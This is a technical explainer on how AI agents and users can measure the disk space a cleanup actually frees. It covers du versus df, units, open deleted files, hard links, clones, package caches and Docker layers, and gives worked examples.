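# Measuring and Honestly Reporting the Disk Space an AI Agent Has Freed

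## What du and df measure, and what it means to free space

Freeing disk space means returning storage to the filesystem, the part of an operating system that organises data on a disk, so that it can hold new files. People now give this job to AI agents, which are language models that run commands on a computer to carry out a task and then report to the user. Suppose a user with a nearly full disk asks an agent to make room. The agent deletes 40 GB of old downloads and build files and reports "freed 40 GB". The user then runs df, the standard command for checking how much space a filesystem has left, and sees the same figure as before. The files have gone from their folders, and the agent added up their sizes correctly, but it measured only what it removed, and removing files is a separate event from recovering their space.

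The agent's figure in such a case typically comes from a second command, du. NetApp's *Why the result of linux commands "df" and "du" are different* explains that du walks through a target and counts the space each object uses, while df queries the filesystem for its current usage. An agent needs du to find large folders and df to check whether a user has room for a system update.

### Blocks, inodes and names

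A filesystem divides a disk into blocks, the smallest units of storage it allocates to files. A block is often 4,096 bytes long, and a file normally takes up whole blocks, so a 10,000-byte file takes up three, or 12,288 bytes. A file's length in bytes is its apparent size, and the space its blocks take up is its allocated size. The manual for GNU *du*, the version on most Linux systems, gives the example of a file that contains only the word "zoo". Its apparent size is 3 bytes, but it may take up anywhere from nothing to 16 KiB or more of disk space, depending on the filesystem.

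An item's apparent size can also exceed the space it occupies on disk, and for large items the difference matters. *Disk free space*, an Eclectic Light Company explainer on Mac storage, reports that the application Parallels Desktop has a size of 648 MB and occupies 650.5 MB on disk, while Apple's developer package Xcode may show a size of 35.6 GB but occupy only 18.86 GB, probably because of compression and of files that share blocks or leave some out. An agent that deleted that copy of Xcode and reported its apparent size would claim nearly twice the space that the package took up.

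Every file has an inode, a record that holds the file's metadata and the location of its blocks. The fields listed in Debian's *inode(7)* include the file's size in bytes, the number of blocks allocated to it, and the link count. Linux counts these blocks in units of 512 bytes. For the 10,000-byte file above, the size field holds 10,000 and the block field holds 24.

The file's name is stored elsewhere. A directory is in essence a table, and each entry in it pairs a name with an inode number. Nothing prevents two entries, in the same directory or in different ones, from carrying the same number. Each of these names is a hard link to the file, and the link count records how many there are. (Windows uses other terms for these structures, but there too a file's name and its data are separate things.)

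### What happens when a file is deleted

On Linux and other Unix-like systems, programs delete a file with a call named unlink. *unlink(2)*, the Linux manual page, describes it as deleting "a name and possibly the file it refers to". Removing the name is the first of several steps that may end with the file itself being deleted.

Before deleting a file, the system checks that the caller has write access to the directory containing the file's name, because deletion edits that directory. If the check fails, the filesystem is read-only, or the file is marked immutable, the call returns an error and the file is unchanged. An agent that adds up file sizes before deleting and ignores these errors will count such files as removed.

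If the check succeeds, the system removes the directory entry and lowers the link count by one. *unlink(3p)*, which documents the same call in POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems, specifies that the system frees the space once the count reaches zero and no process has the file open. If the count is still above zero, the file keeps all its blocks and remains available under its other names. If the count is zero but a process still has the file open, the name disappears at once, but the system keeps the contents until the last process closes the file.

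A symbolic link is a small file that holds the path of another file, and deleting the link does not delete the target. By default du counts only the link itself, but with the option -L it counts the target instead. An agent could therefore measure a link with du -L, see 40 GB, delete the link and free almost no space.

The two manual pages cover names and open files, which were the only things that could keep a file's data in use on older filesystems. Newer filesystems also let files share blocks with clones and snapshots. A clone is a copy that shares its blocks with the original until one of the two changes, and a snapshot is a frozen view of a volume that keeps the blocks it refers to. On these systems, an inode can disappear while its blocks remain in use. A block becomes free only when no file name, open file, clone or snapshot refers to it.

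### How du arrives at its total

Given a folder, du visits every directory beneath it. For each entry, it reads the inode and counts the allocated blocks rather than the length in bytes. It skips inodes it has already counted, adds the space the directories themselves occupy, and prints a total for each directory. The Open Group's *du*, part of the POSIX specification, requires the command to count a file only once, even when the file has names under different folders given to the same command.

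That safeguard applies only within a single run of du. If two folders share a 5 GB file through hard links and an agent runs du on each folder separately, adding the results counts the file twice. Running du once on both folders avoids this, but the order of the folders then affects which one's total includes the 5 GB, as GNU notes. An agent that reads only the first folder's total and then deletes that folder would expect to free 5 GB that the second folder still holds.

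Other errors come from where du looks. When du cannot read a directory, it prints an error message and leaves the contents out of the total. Agents often discard error messages to keep their output short, which makes an incomplete total look complete. By default, du also crosses into other filesystems attached below the starting folder. A total for the root directory may therefore include an external drive, where deleting files frees no space on the full internal disk. The option -x keeps du on one filesystem. cPanel's *Why is the disk space reported different when running du vs df* describes another case, in which someone attaches a filesystem to a folder that already contains files. The old files still take up space and df still counts them, but du can no longer reach them by name.

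Even a complete walk yields an estimate. The GNU manual's *du* page, in the fuller copy at manpagez, lists four reasons. Operating systems normally leave out duplicate and backup blocks and error-correction data, so du can come out too low. Where files share blocks, du typically counts the space they would need if each had its own copy, so it can come out too high. Compressed filesystems may report the uncompressed size, and network filesystems have long had trouble passing accurate figures from server to client. The manual concludes that du's output is better treated as an estimate of the size of a conventional backup of the files. It is useful to read a du figure in an agent's report the same way, as roughly the space a copy would take. Deleting the files may free much less.

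### How df arrives at its figures

df visits no files at all. Each filesystem keeps running counts of its blocks, and df reads them. *statvfs(2)*, the manual page for the library call that returns these counts, names the three that matter here: the total number of blocks, the number of free blocks, and the number of free blocks for unprivileged users. Free space is every unused block, and available space is the part that an ordinary user may fill. The "Available" column of df shows the latter.

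Used space comes from subtraction. In the source code of df from BusyBox, a compact set of Unix commands of which Google hosts a copy, used blocks are simply total blocks minus free blocks. A mailing-list message by Mills (2020) quotes a real example from another participant, Andrei Borzenkov, whose disk had blocks of 4,096 bytes:

| Count | Blocks | In GB |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total | 115,164,174 | 471.7 |
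| Free | 49,153,062 | 201.3 |
| Used (total minus free) | 66,011,112 | 270.4 |
| Available to ordinary users | 43,297,293 | 177.3 |

About 24 GB of the free space on this disk was unavailable to ordinary users. Such a gap is usually space reserved for the system administrator. df printed total, used and available space but not free space, so anyone who subtracts used from total will overstate how much space ordinary users have.

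The "used" figure in df counts every block that is not free, including blocks that can't be found by walking through the folders. IBM points out in a support note that df counts the filesystem's own metadata as well as files and directories. It also counts the blocks of a deleted file that something still refers to. So if du falls by 40 GB after a cleanup but df doesn't change, the first thing to suspect is a remaining reference. df can also lag behind du. On NetApp's storage systems, deleted objects keep their space until the system reclaims the blocks, so du drops at once and df follows slowly.

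df describes a whole filesystem, whichever path the user gives it. According to the manual for GNU's *df*, naming a file or folder selects the filesystem that contains it. Running df on a Downloads folder thus gives no information about the size of that folder, and running it on a path on the wrong disk gives no information about the cleanup.

The percentage column is a poor basis for any claim. *df(1p)*, the POSIX page for the command, defines the percentage as used space divided by the sum of used and available space, rounded up to a whole number. For Borzenkov's disk this gives 60.4 per cent, which df printed as 61. Dividing by the size of the whole disk would have given 57.3. BusyBox rounds to the nearest whole number, so it would print 60 for the same disk. On a 2 TB disk one percentage point can be 20 GB, half of what the agent in the opening example claimed to have freed.

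### GB, GiB and bare block counts

A gigabyte (GB) is 1,000,000,000 bytes. A gibibyte (GiB) is 2 to the power of 30, or 1,073,741,824 bytes, which is 7.4 per cent more. A folder of 18 GiB is therefore the same size as one of 19.3 GB. The two units can be confused when a tool prints only "G", or when an agent copies the number and adds a unit out of habit.

In the GNU tools, -h ("human-readable") uses powers of 1024, and --si uses powers of 1000. Without either option the output is a count of display blocks, and GNU warns that the size of these blocks is independent of the filesystem's own block size. POSIX sets the default at 512 bytes for both du and df, whereas the GNU versions normally use 1,024. The same 18 GiB folder then appears in four ways:

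| Command | Unit | Output for 18 GiB |
|---|---|---:|
| du -s, POSIX default | 512 bytes | 37,748,736 |
| du -s, GNU default | 1,024 bytes | 18,874,368 |
| du -sh, GNU | powers of 1024 | 18G |
| du -s --si, GNU | powers of 1000 | 20G |

The last line shows 20 because GNU rounds fractions up. Confusing the first two defaults is the most serious mistake, since an agent that reads a count of 512-byte units as kilobytes doubles its result. The -k option prevents this by forcing 1,024-byte units in both versions.

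Apple's Finder and Windows File Explorer both write "GB", but the Finder uses powers of 1000 and File Explorer uses powers of 1024. Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers, prints the totals of its cleanup commands in powers of 1000. If an agent frees 18 GiB on a Mac and reports "18 GB" from du -h, it will appear to have understated its work when the user looks at the Finder. If it subtracts a Docker total from a df -h reading without converting, the result will be wrong because the two numbers are in different units.

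Rounding adds a smaller error. If a cleanup raises available space from 12.0 GiB to 49.3 GiB, df -h shows 12G before and 50G after, and subtracting gives 38 GiB instead of the true 37.3. Taking both readings in bytes or 1,024-byte units and converting after the subtraction avoids this.

### Removed size, tool total and measured gain

After a cleanup, an agent may have three different figures, any of which it might report as the space "freed".

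The removed size is the total allocated size of the items that the cleanup deleted. The agent has to collect it from du or the inodes before the deletion. The tool total is the figure that a cleanup command prints, such as Docker's "Total reclaimed space". It depends on how the tool counts, and a user can't tell from the printed line alone whether the tool added up apparent sizes, added up allocated sizes or read the available space from the disk. The measured gain is the rise in available space from before the cleanup to after it, and it is the only one of the three figures that reliably shows how the disk changed.

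Removed size and measured gain are connected by simple accounting. Leaving aside small changes in metadata and in any reserve,

measured gain = removed size − space still referred to + net change from other activity

Suppose an agent deletes 40 GB of files, but a running program still has 6 GB of them open, and meanwhile a download writes 3 GB of new data. The measured gain is 40 − 6 − 3 = 31 GB. The 6 GB were never released, so a report of 40 GB freed would wrongly count them. The 3 GB were released and then filled again, so the measured gain understates what the cleanup did. A df reading alone cannot separate the two, which is one reason to record the size of the removed files as well, even though it is weaker evidence of space gained.

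The tool total doesn't correspond to a fixed term in this equation. It often includes some of the same files as the removed size, so adding the two can count those files twice. An agent can easily make this mistake if it measures a cache folder with du, runs the command that clears the cache, and then includes both the du figure and the command's own total in its final sum.

### Files in the Trash

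Moving files to the Trash on a Mac or Linux desktop, or to the Recycle Bin on Windows, frees no space. When the move stays on the same volume, the system removes the file's entry from one directory and adds an entry for the same file to another. The file still has a name, and its data stays in the same blocks.

This would account for everything the user saw in the opening example. After the agent moves 40 GB from Downloads to the Trash, du shows that Downloads is 40 GB smaller, but df shows no change. Running du on the user's whole home folder would usually show no change either, because the Trash for the main disk is normally inside it. Strictly, the removed size is also zero, because the agent moved the 40 GB and deleted nothing.

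Agents can have good reason to move files to the Trash, since a user can restore them from there, whereas rm unlinks them directly. The space is freed only when someone empties the Trash, and the rule on references still applies to the files at that point. Emptying the Trash can also free more space than the agent's files occupied. If the Trash already held 10 GB from the previous month and the agent added 40 GB, emptying it may increase available space by 50 GB.

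## Deleted files that a running program still holds open

Emptying the Trash or running rm removes a file's last directory entry, but a program that has the file open can still keep its blocks in use. Logs are the usual example. A service opens its log when it starts and may write to it for months, and an agent looking for large files to delete is likely to find it.

When a program opens a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, gives it a file descriptor, a number the program uses to read and write the file. The program then no longer needs the file's name. The kernel keeps the file's contents until two counts reach zero: the link count in the inode and a count in memory of running programs' references to the file. *t_unlink.c* (Kerrisk, 2025) is a short C program that demonstrates the resulting delay between deleting a file and freeing its space. On a local disk, a reboot also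 frees the space, because no process survives to hold the file open.

### One log file from creation to closing

Suppose a service writes a 30 GB log, an agent deletes the log, and the service keeps writing to it. The last two columns show how much of this file each command counts.

| Event | Names | Open descriptors | du | df (used) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Service creates and opens the log | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
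| Service writes 30 GB | 1 | 1 | 30 GB | 30 GB |
| Agent deletes the log | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 GB |
| Service writes 2 GB more | 0 | 1 | 0 | 32 GB |
| Service closes the log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the deletion, the removed size is 30 GB but the measured gain is zero. An hour later the gain is negative, because the service has used another 2 GB that a search by file name won't find.

SUSE's *Different free disk space reported by df and du commands* demonstrates most of this sequence on a real system. The test creates a file of 512,000,000 bytes in /media, where both du and df then show 489M. It then opens the file in vi and deletes it from a second terminal. Afterward, du shows 4.0K, but df still shows 489M.

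Red Hat's *Why is space not being freed from disk after deleting a file* describes a Java application server that still held open a deleted log, server.log, of 33,955,068,440 bytes (about 34 GB). The space came back only when someone restarted the java process.

*Tracking Down Deleted-But-Still-Open Files* describes a full /tmp. df showed 4.6G used and nothing available, while du found only 708K. An agent that deleted every file it found there would have freed less than a megabyte. Nearly all the space was taken up by one deleted file of 4,909,318,144 bytes that a bash process still had open.

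### Finding the files

The standard tool is lsof, which lists open files and the processes that hold them. Its option +L1 selects files with a link count below one, meaning files with no remaining names. lsof's *Tutorial* gives the command `lsof -a +L1 /home` for searching only the filesystem mounted at /home. The -a tells lsof to list only files that meet both conditions. Without it, lsof combines the conditions with "or", and the list would also include every ordinary open file on /home.

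An empty list from lsof doesn't prove that no deleted files are still open. If /tmp is an ordinary folder on the main disk rather than its own filesystem, giving lsof the path /tmp doesn't search the disk that contains it. The agent has to give the disk's mount point, which df prints. Permissions can also hide files, so the search should run as the administrator where possible. lsof returns exit code 1 both when it finds nothing and when an error occurs. With the option -Q, an empty search returns 0, so a script can tell the two apart.

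On Linux, an agent without lsof can look in the directory /proc/PID/fd, where PID is a process's number. According to the manual page *proc_pid_fd(5)*, this directory holds one symbolic link for each file the process has open. If the file has been deleted, the link's target ends in "(deleted)". The kernel checks permissions here too, so an agent running as an ordinary user may be unable to read the entries of other users' processes. Unlike lsof, the directory also leaves out running program files and loaded libraries, which can keep their disk blocks after deletion without an open descriptor.

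In *Discrepancies Between df And du Outputs*, Gabel searched the same directories on a Solaris-type system for files with a link count of zero and found a deleted log of 2,125,803,025 bytes. The gap between df and du was 2,132,975,616 bytes, only 0.3 per cent more. A match that close is good evidence that the search has found the main cause. A large remainder would suggest another cause, such as folders that du couldn't read or a reference that the kernel itself keeps. lsof's *Tutorial* warns that such kernel references can persist with no process attached, and lsof cannot find them.

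### Adding up their sizes

lsof prints a line for each descriptor, so one file can appear many times. The /tmp listing shows this with a deleted file that seven apache2 processes had open. All seven lines carry the same inode number, 42. That file was empty, so the repetition did no harm, but if it had held 2 GB, a simple sum would have given 14 GB.

The command in Red Hat's article makes this mistake because it adds the size on every line that mentions a deleted file. The article also calls the total a number of blocks, although the sizes in its examples are in bytes. Multiplying the total by a block size would overstate the space by a factor of hundreds.

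Repeats can be removed by keeping one line for each combination of device and inode number before adding the sizes. The inode number alone isn't enough when the list covers several filesystems, because each filesystem numbers its own inodes. A process's threads can add more repeats, and *lsof(8)* lists -K i as the option for ignoring threads. The size column sometimes holds a position in the file instead of its size, which the -s option prevents.

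Even the corrected sum uses apparent sizes, so it can overstate the space if a file is sparse. On Linux, running `stat -L` on the descriptor's entry under `/proc` shows the allocated blocks.

### Closing or restarting the program

When a process ends, the kernel closes all its descriptors. Red Hat therefore recommends shutting the program down normally, and using the kill command only if that fails. A forced shutdown can lose writes that the program might have finished during a normal one. Either way, the service is unavailable until it starts again, so an agent should ask before shutting it down.

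If several processes hold the deleted file open, its space is freed only when all of them have closed it. Stopping one of the seven apache2 processes would have freed no space. A child process can also inherit a descriptor from its parent and keep the file open after the parent exits.

### Having the program reopen its log

Many services can close their log and open a new one without stopping. They do this when they receive a signal, a short message that the kernel delivers to a process. System administrators rely on this for log rotation, the regular replacement of a growing log with a new one.

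Linux systems usually rotate logs with logrotate. In its normal mode, it renames the old log and can create a new one under the original name. Renaming doesn't change the inode or the service's descriptor, so the service keeps writing to the old file. The sample configuration in *logrotate(8)* therefore sends the service a HUP signal after each rotation. A Fedora mailing list contributor quoted in *logrotate(8) and copytruncate as default* (Walters, 2013) says that this loses no messages, and that at worst a few go into the old file before the service switches.

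If that step fails, rotation can leave large deleted files open. dp.cx's *Finding deleted files that are still opened by a process* describes a server that had run out of space although du found only about 60 GB in use. The logging service rsyslogd still held open two rotated logs, of 25.1 GB and 18.7 GB, that had been deleted. Compression can have the same effect, since it normally writes a smaller copy and deletes the original. Logrotate's delaycompress option postpones compression until the next rotation, for programs that keep writing to the old log for a while.

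Sending a program a signal is less disruptive than restarting it, if the program supports the signal. The agent needs to check this first, because HUP terminates a program that isn't set up to handle it.

### Truncating through the descriptor

Truncating a file shortens it, here to zero or almost zero bytes, and frees its blocks while the program still has it open. A deleted file has no path to truncate, but on Linux its entry under /proc can be truncated instead. In Red Hat's example, writing a single line break to /proc/25575/fd/33 replaces the contents of the file that process 25575 holds open as descriptor 33.

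Truncating the open file normally frees its space at once, and the service keeps running. The risk depends on what the file is. Red Hat warns that programs may behave inconsistently when a file they are using suddenly shrinks, and restricts the method to administrators who are certain it will do no harm. The file in its example appears to belong to an Oracle database, where the damage could be far worse than losing some log entries.

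Truncation also destroys the last copy of the contents. Until then, anyone with permission can read the deleted file through its descriptor, as Gabel did to see what the log contained. An agent that has deleted the wrong file can recover it by copying from the descriptor, as long as the program hasn't closed the file.

Truncation also doesn't restore the file's name, so the service keeps writing to a file that du cannot count, and the disk can fill up again. Gabel calls truncation a quick workaround and a proper restart the better option.

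### Why a truncated log can appear to keep its size

Each open file has an offset, the position where the next read or write happens. If a program opened its log in append mode, the kernel puts every write at the current end of the file, so after a truncation the next entry goes at the beginning.

If the program did not open the log in append mode, its write offset stays where it was after the file is truncated. Hume and Dik (2009) explained in an online discussion that the next write lands at that old position, and everything before it reads as null bytes. The file is now sparse, and its empty stretches take up no blocks. If an agent truncates a 30 GB log, one new entry can bring its apparent size back to 30 GB while it occupies only a block or so. The truncation freed the space, but it appears to have failed because a directory listing shows the apparent size. Red Hat Bugzilla's *copytruncate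 not truncating* (2006) records a complaint of this kind, and a reply suggests comparing du's output with and without --apparent-size.

Medianu's *log write to server.log does not append to the file as expected* reports the problem in version 5.0.0 of JBoss, the Java application server in Red Hat's 34 GB case. After the log was truncated, the server kept writing at the old offset, probably because it hadn't opened the log in append mode.

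A program that moves to the end of the file before each write, instead of using append mode, can still leave a sparse file if a truncation falls between the move and the write. Segrave (2016), in *race condition causes copytruncate log rotation problems*, found that this could happen with the logging program syslog-ng on servers handling perhaps 300 log messages a second. A program can also lose append mode while it runs. MongoDB's bug report *implementation of server logRotate command breaks O_APPEND semantics* traces sparse logs to the database's own rotation command, after which writes no longer went to the end of the file.

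The descriptor's current state is therefore worth checking. `lsof +fg` prints the flags of each open file, where AP means append mode. The same information is in `/proc/PID/fdinfo`, which also gives the current offset, according to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_fdinfo(5)* (2025).

These problems affect logrotate's copytruncate option too. It copies the log and then truncates the original, for programs that cannot be told to close their log. Entries written between the two steps may be lost, and the copy needs space that a full disk may not have.

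### Network filesystems

NFS, a common system for sharing files between Unix-like machines, traditionally works differently. According to lecture notes from Stony Brook University, the server doesn't track which files its clients have open, so an ordinary deletion would remove a file that a program was still using. To avoid this, the client renames the file and has the server remove it only when the program closes it.

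The new name begins with .nfs, which hides the file from a plain directory listing. The file still has a name, so du continues to count it, and the usage that du and df report does not fall. lsof +L1 misses it for the same reason. Deleting the .nfs file directly may not help, since *unlink(2)* lists such files among those that can return a "busy" error. Running lsof on the client can identify the process, but running it on the server cannot, because there it lists only the server's own processes.

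The renaming works only when the same machine uses and deletes the file. According to sirainen.fi's *nfs coding howto*, a client cannot detect whether other clients have the file open. Deleting it from a second machine may therefore free the space at once and cause errors in the program on the first. The renamed file can also remain after the program has stopped running. NetApp's *What are .nfsXXXX files and how do I delete them* says this can happen if the client disconnects or reboots before it sends the final deletion.

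In some newer systems, the server itself removes the deleted file's name and keeps the data until the last program closes the file, as happens on a local Linux disk. NetApp supports this in version 9.12.1 of its ONTAP storage software, with clients running Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8.7 or 9.1.

### Windows

On Windows, an agent that tries to delete an open file will often get an error. A program holds an open file through a handle, the counterpart of a descriptor. When it opens the file, it sets whether others may delete it. Microsoft's *DeleteFileA function (fileapi.h)* states that deletion fails unless the existing handles allow it. Most programs don't allow deletion, as Eryk Sun pointed out in a comment on a software bug report. When deletion fails, the file keeps its name and still takes up disk space.

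If the handles do allow deletion, the traditional method marks the file for deletion, and Windows removes it when the last handle closes. Until then, new attempts to open the file fail with "access denied". Windows 10 first tries a method closer to the Unix one, which is supported by NTFS, the usual filesystem on Windows system drives. According to Microsoft's *FILE_DISPOSITION_INFORMATION_EX structure (ntddk.h)*, this method removes the name promptly, but programs that already had the file open can keep reading and writing its data until they close it.

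## Hard links, clones and shared layers

Deleting a file that no program has open can still leave its blocks in use, because other files may refer to the same data. Backup programs, package managers and container software often save space by storing data once and referring to it from many places. An agent can therefore delete a folder that measures 9 GB and free only 1 GB.

### How much a deletion frees

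One rule covers hard links, clones and container images alike. Deleting a set of items, S, frees the blocks whose every reference lies in S:

freed(S) = total size of the blocks b for which refs(b) ⊆ S

Here refs(b) stands for everything that refers to block b, and ⊆ means "lies entirely within". A single reference from outside S keeps the block in use, whether it comes from another file name, a clone, an image or a snapshot.

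Suppose directories A and B share 8 GB of data, and each holds another 1 GB of its own. Nothing else refers to this data.

| | A | B | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Space occupied | 9 GB | 9 GB | 18 GB | 10 GB |
| Space freed by deletion | 1 GB | 1 GB | 2 GB | 10 GB |

Savings for individual items therefore can't be added together. An agent that measures each directory separately and adds the sizes expects to free 18 GB, more than the two directories occupy, while one that adds the correct saving from deleting each directory on its own expects only 2 GB.

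This matters most when an agent gives the user a list of things to delete. If the list shows A at 9 GB, the user may delete A and free only 1 GB. If it shows each directory at 1 GB, the user may decide that neither is worth deleting. The list needs an entry for the pair showing that deleting both would free 10 GB.

When directories share data, measuring available space after each deletion doesn't show how much of the freed space to attribute to each directory, because the readings depend on the order of deletion. Suppose directories A and B each hold 1 GB of their own data and share another 8 GB. If the agent deletes A and then B, available space rises by 1 GB and then by 9 GB. If it deletes B first, the 9 GB appears to come from A. If a third directory also refers to the shared 8 GB, deleting both A and B frees only 2 GB.

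### Hard links

du counts an inode only once per run, so separate runs can count the same file several times. Tait (2025), in *"du" is double-counting hard links when multiple arguments specified*, gives an example with three dated backup folders, where a file that did not change between backups is stored once and has a name in each folder.

| Backup | All three in one run | Three separate runs |
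|---|---:|---:|
| 26 October | 8.1G | 8.1G |
| 22 October | 6.7G | 8.2G |
| 19 October | 6.7G | 8.2G |

Tait used the single run to see how much space deleting the oldest backups would free. This works for the last folder in the list. Its 6.7G consists of files that du had not already counted in the other two, so deleting it frees about that much if no other folder links to those files. The middle folder's figure is less useful because it may include files that the oldest backup also holds.

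An agent can use this generally by listing the folders it will keep before those it will delete. The figures for the folders it will delete then add up to the space that deleting all of them would free, as long as files are shared only through hard links and the run includes every folder with a link to those files.

The method depends on the version of du. Tait reported the bug because the single run stopped working after an upgrade to Ubuntu 25.10. On another server, du now gave 42G for each of three backups, whether it was run once on all three or separately on each. The report concerns rust-coreutils, a rewrite of the GNU commands in Rust. GNU's version includes a test, the Free Software Foundation's *hard-link.sh*, which checks that du counts a hard-linked file once by default and lists it twice with the option --count-links. An agent can check how its du behaves by hard-linking one file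 into two test folders and running du on both.

A more direct test uses the link count in the inode. Kylheku (2019), in the mailing-list message *Re: feature request du/find*, pointed out that a directory tree wholly contains a file only if the number of the file's names in the tree equals its link count. If a file has three names and two of them are in the tree, deleting the tree leaves the third name and all the data. Looking only for files with a link count of one is too strict, because it misses a file whose two names are both in the tree.

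Kylheku suggested adding an option to du that counts the names of each file as it meets them, and adds the file's size only when it has found them all. On Linux, an agent can do the same with find and awk:

```
find A B -xdev -type f -printf '%D %i %n %b\n' |
awk '{k=$1" "$2; if (++seen[k]==$3) s+=$4} END {printf "%.0f\n", s*512}'
```

The first line prints each file's device, inode number, link count and allocated blocks. The second adds up the blocks of files whose names are all in A or B, and prints the total in bytes. The two directories must not overlap, or find will list some names twice.

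The WinSxS folder in Windows has the same problem. It holds copies of Windows components, mostly as hard links to files elsewhere in Windows. Microsoft's *Determine the Actual Size of the WinSxS Folder* gives an example in which File Explorer shows the folder as 4.98 GB. Counting each file once reduces this to 4.88 GB, but 4.38 GB of that belongs to files that Windows also uses under other names. The folder's real overhead is 507.18 MB, about a tenth of the figure in File Explorer.

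An agent can get this breakdown by running `Dism.exe /Online /Cleanup-Image /AnalyzeComponentStore` as an administrator. A cleanup may not free even the 507 MB, since the same output lists no packages that it could remove. Microsoft warns that deleting files directly from the folder can leave a PC unable to boot.

Raymond (2016) writes in *How can I find out how much disk space the WinSxS folder is really occupying?* that simple size calculations ignore hard links partly because it isn't clear how to account for them. If two folders share a file, there is no single right way to assign it to one of them, but there is a definite answer to how much space a particular deletion would free.

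### Clones

Unlike a hard link, a clone has its own inode and shares only blocks with the original. Its link count therefore doesn't show the sharing, and du counts both files in full.

On a Mac, duplicating a file in the Finder normally creates a clone if the disk uses APFS, Apple's current filesystem. The Eclectic Light Company's *Free space on an APFS volume is an illusion* gives the example of a disk with 500 GB free. After a user clones a 100 GB file, the Finder lists the copy at 100 GB, but the disk should still have 500 GB free.

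The Eclectic Light Company's *When the Finder's size 'on disk' is misleading* reports a test using a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose disk is stored in files on the real one. The tester cloned the machine on a 120 GB section of disk that held nothing else large, then filled the clone with new data. Disk Utility, Apple's tool for managing disks, showed the total space in use at each stage.

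| | Size "on disk" in the Finder | Space used, from Disk Utility's totals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 53.83 GB | 53.83 GB |
| Clone when new | 54.57 GB | 0.74 GB |
| Clone after filling | 54.57 GB | 65.05 GB |

An agent that deleted the new clone and reported the Finder's figure would have claimed to free 54.57 GB when it had freed only about 0.74 GB. Deleting only the original at that point would also have freed little, because the clone still shared nearly all of the original's blocks. By the end of the test, deleting the clone would have freed about 65 GB, 10.48 GB more than the Finder showed.

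Disk Utility also gave a wrong total shortly after the cloning, when it listed other volumes as taking up −11.43 GB. An agent that sees an impossible figure like this should wait and measure again.

### Tools that report unshared size

Some filesystems can report how much of a file's data is not shared. On APFS, a program can request this figure as an attribute called the private size. The macOS manual page *GETATTRLIST(2)* defines it as the number of bytes that are not "trapped inside a clone or snapshot" and that deleting the file would free immediately. This is almost exactly the figure an agent needs for a single file.

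Two identical clones can each have a private size near zero even though deleting both would free all their data, so adding private sizes underestimates the total, as with the 2 GB for directories A and B. The definition also applies only when the whole file is deleted. If the file has a second hard link, deleting one name frees nothing. And because the attribute comes from a system call, an agent may need to write a short program to read it.

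The same call also returns a clone ID, which is identical for files that are pure clones of each other, and the number of full clones. An agent can use these fields to check whether it is about to delete every member of a group of clones. Once a clone has partly changed, these fields no longer describe all of the sharing.

Apple also provides a flag for files that may share blocks, but it is weak evidence that they still do. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *How can you tell whether a file has been ‘cloned’ in APFS?* (2021), the flag shows only that a file was once part of a clone. The other copy may have since been deleted, in which case deleting the file could free its full size.

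On Btrfs, a Linux filesystem that supports clones and snapshots, the command `btrfs filesystem du` prints three figures. Btrfs documents them as the total size, the exclusive size that no other file shares, and "set shared", which is the shared data that the files in a folder refer to. If A and B share their 8 GB through clones and sit in the same parent folder, the output would be:

| Folder | Total | Exclusive | Set shared |
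|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 9 GB | 1 GB | 8 GB |
| B | 9 GB | 1 GB | 8 GB |
| Parent of A and B | 18 GB | 2 GB | 8 GB |

The command counts the shared 8 GB only once for the parent. According to a comment in its source code, *filesystem-du.c*, simply adding up shared data would count some bytes more than once.

The parent folder's exclusive size, 2 GB, is a lower limit on what deleting the folder would free. Adding the set shared size, 8 GB, gives an upper limit of 10 GB. The command can't show where in that range the amount falls, because it relies on a flag that marks data as shared without identifying what else shares it. btrfs_cli's *du.rs*, part of an independent version of the command, describes the exclusive size as all bytes without this flag. Deleting the parent frees 2 GB if a snapshot also holds the 8 GB, or 10 GB if nothing else does. Compression can make both limits less reliable,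 since the space that compressed data occupies is harder to measure.

### Package stores

Software projects often depend on hundreds of third-party packages, and several package managers avoid storing the same package again for each project. One of them, the JavaScript package manager pnpm, keeps package files in a central store and links them into each project's `node_modules` folder. pnpm's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a 1 MB package appears to take up 1 MB in the project and another 1 MB in the store, although it occupies only 1 MB in total.

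Old node_modules folders are an obvious target for an agent looking for space. If ten projects use the same packages from a shared store and each folder measures 1 GB, separate runs of du would add up to 10 GB. But deleting all ten folders while the store remains may free little more than the space their directories took up. Deleting only the store would also free little, because the projects would still refer to the files.

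The type of link affects how an agent can detect the sharing. According to pnpm's *Node-Modules & Hoisting Settings*, pnpm on Linux and Windows tries hard links first by default, then clones, then ordinary copies. On a Mac, it tries clones first. The Linux order is new in version 12, and version 11 tried clones first. Checking link counts will therefore find the sharing on a typical Linux machine but miss it on a Mac.

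If the store is on a different filesystem from the project, pnpm has to copy the files instead of hard-linking them, so deleting node_modules frees their full size. pnpm also clones or copies packages that an installation script or a patch will modify. With the optional "global virtual store", node_modules holds only symbolic links to a central location, so deleting it frees almost nothing.

The Python package manager uv has a similar design. *Caching*, by uv's developer Astral, explains that uv links files from its cache into a project's environment when both are on the same filesystem, and otherwise copies them. Clearing the cache with `uv cache clean` therefore frees little of the data that existing environments still use.

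By default, uv prints an estimate of the space a cleanup reclaimed. The option `--preview-features cache-physical-space` gives a more accurate estimate that accounts for hard links and clones, but it works only on macOS and Linux. If uv can't measure an entry, such as compressed data on Btrfs, it prints a lower bound based on the remaining entries. An agent should clean the cache with uv's own commands, since Astral, uv's developer, warns that removing files from the cache directly is never safe.

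### Container images

A container starts from an image, a package that holds the program to run and the files it needs. According to Docker's *Storage drivers*, an image consists of read-only layers, each recording only the changes from the layer below. Docker stores each layer once, no matter how many images use it.

The command `docker system df -v` shows how much of each image is shared. The shared size is data that at least one other image also uses, and the unique size is data that only this image uses. Docker gives this sample output, in which two stopped containers still use the two alpine images:

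| Image | Size | Shared size | Unique size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| my-curl | 11 MB | 11 MB | 5 B |
| my-jq | 9.623 MB | 8.991 MB | 632.1 kB |
| Unnamed image | 11 MB | 11 MB | 0 B |
| alpine:latest | 4.799 MB | 0 B | 4.799 MB |
| alpine:3.3 | 4.797 MB | 4.797 MB | 0 B |

Removing my-curl alone would free 5 bytes of its 11 MB. The five images together occupy 16.43 MB, according to the summary that the same command prints without -v, but their sizes add up to 41.2 MB and their unique sizes to 5.4 MB.

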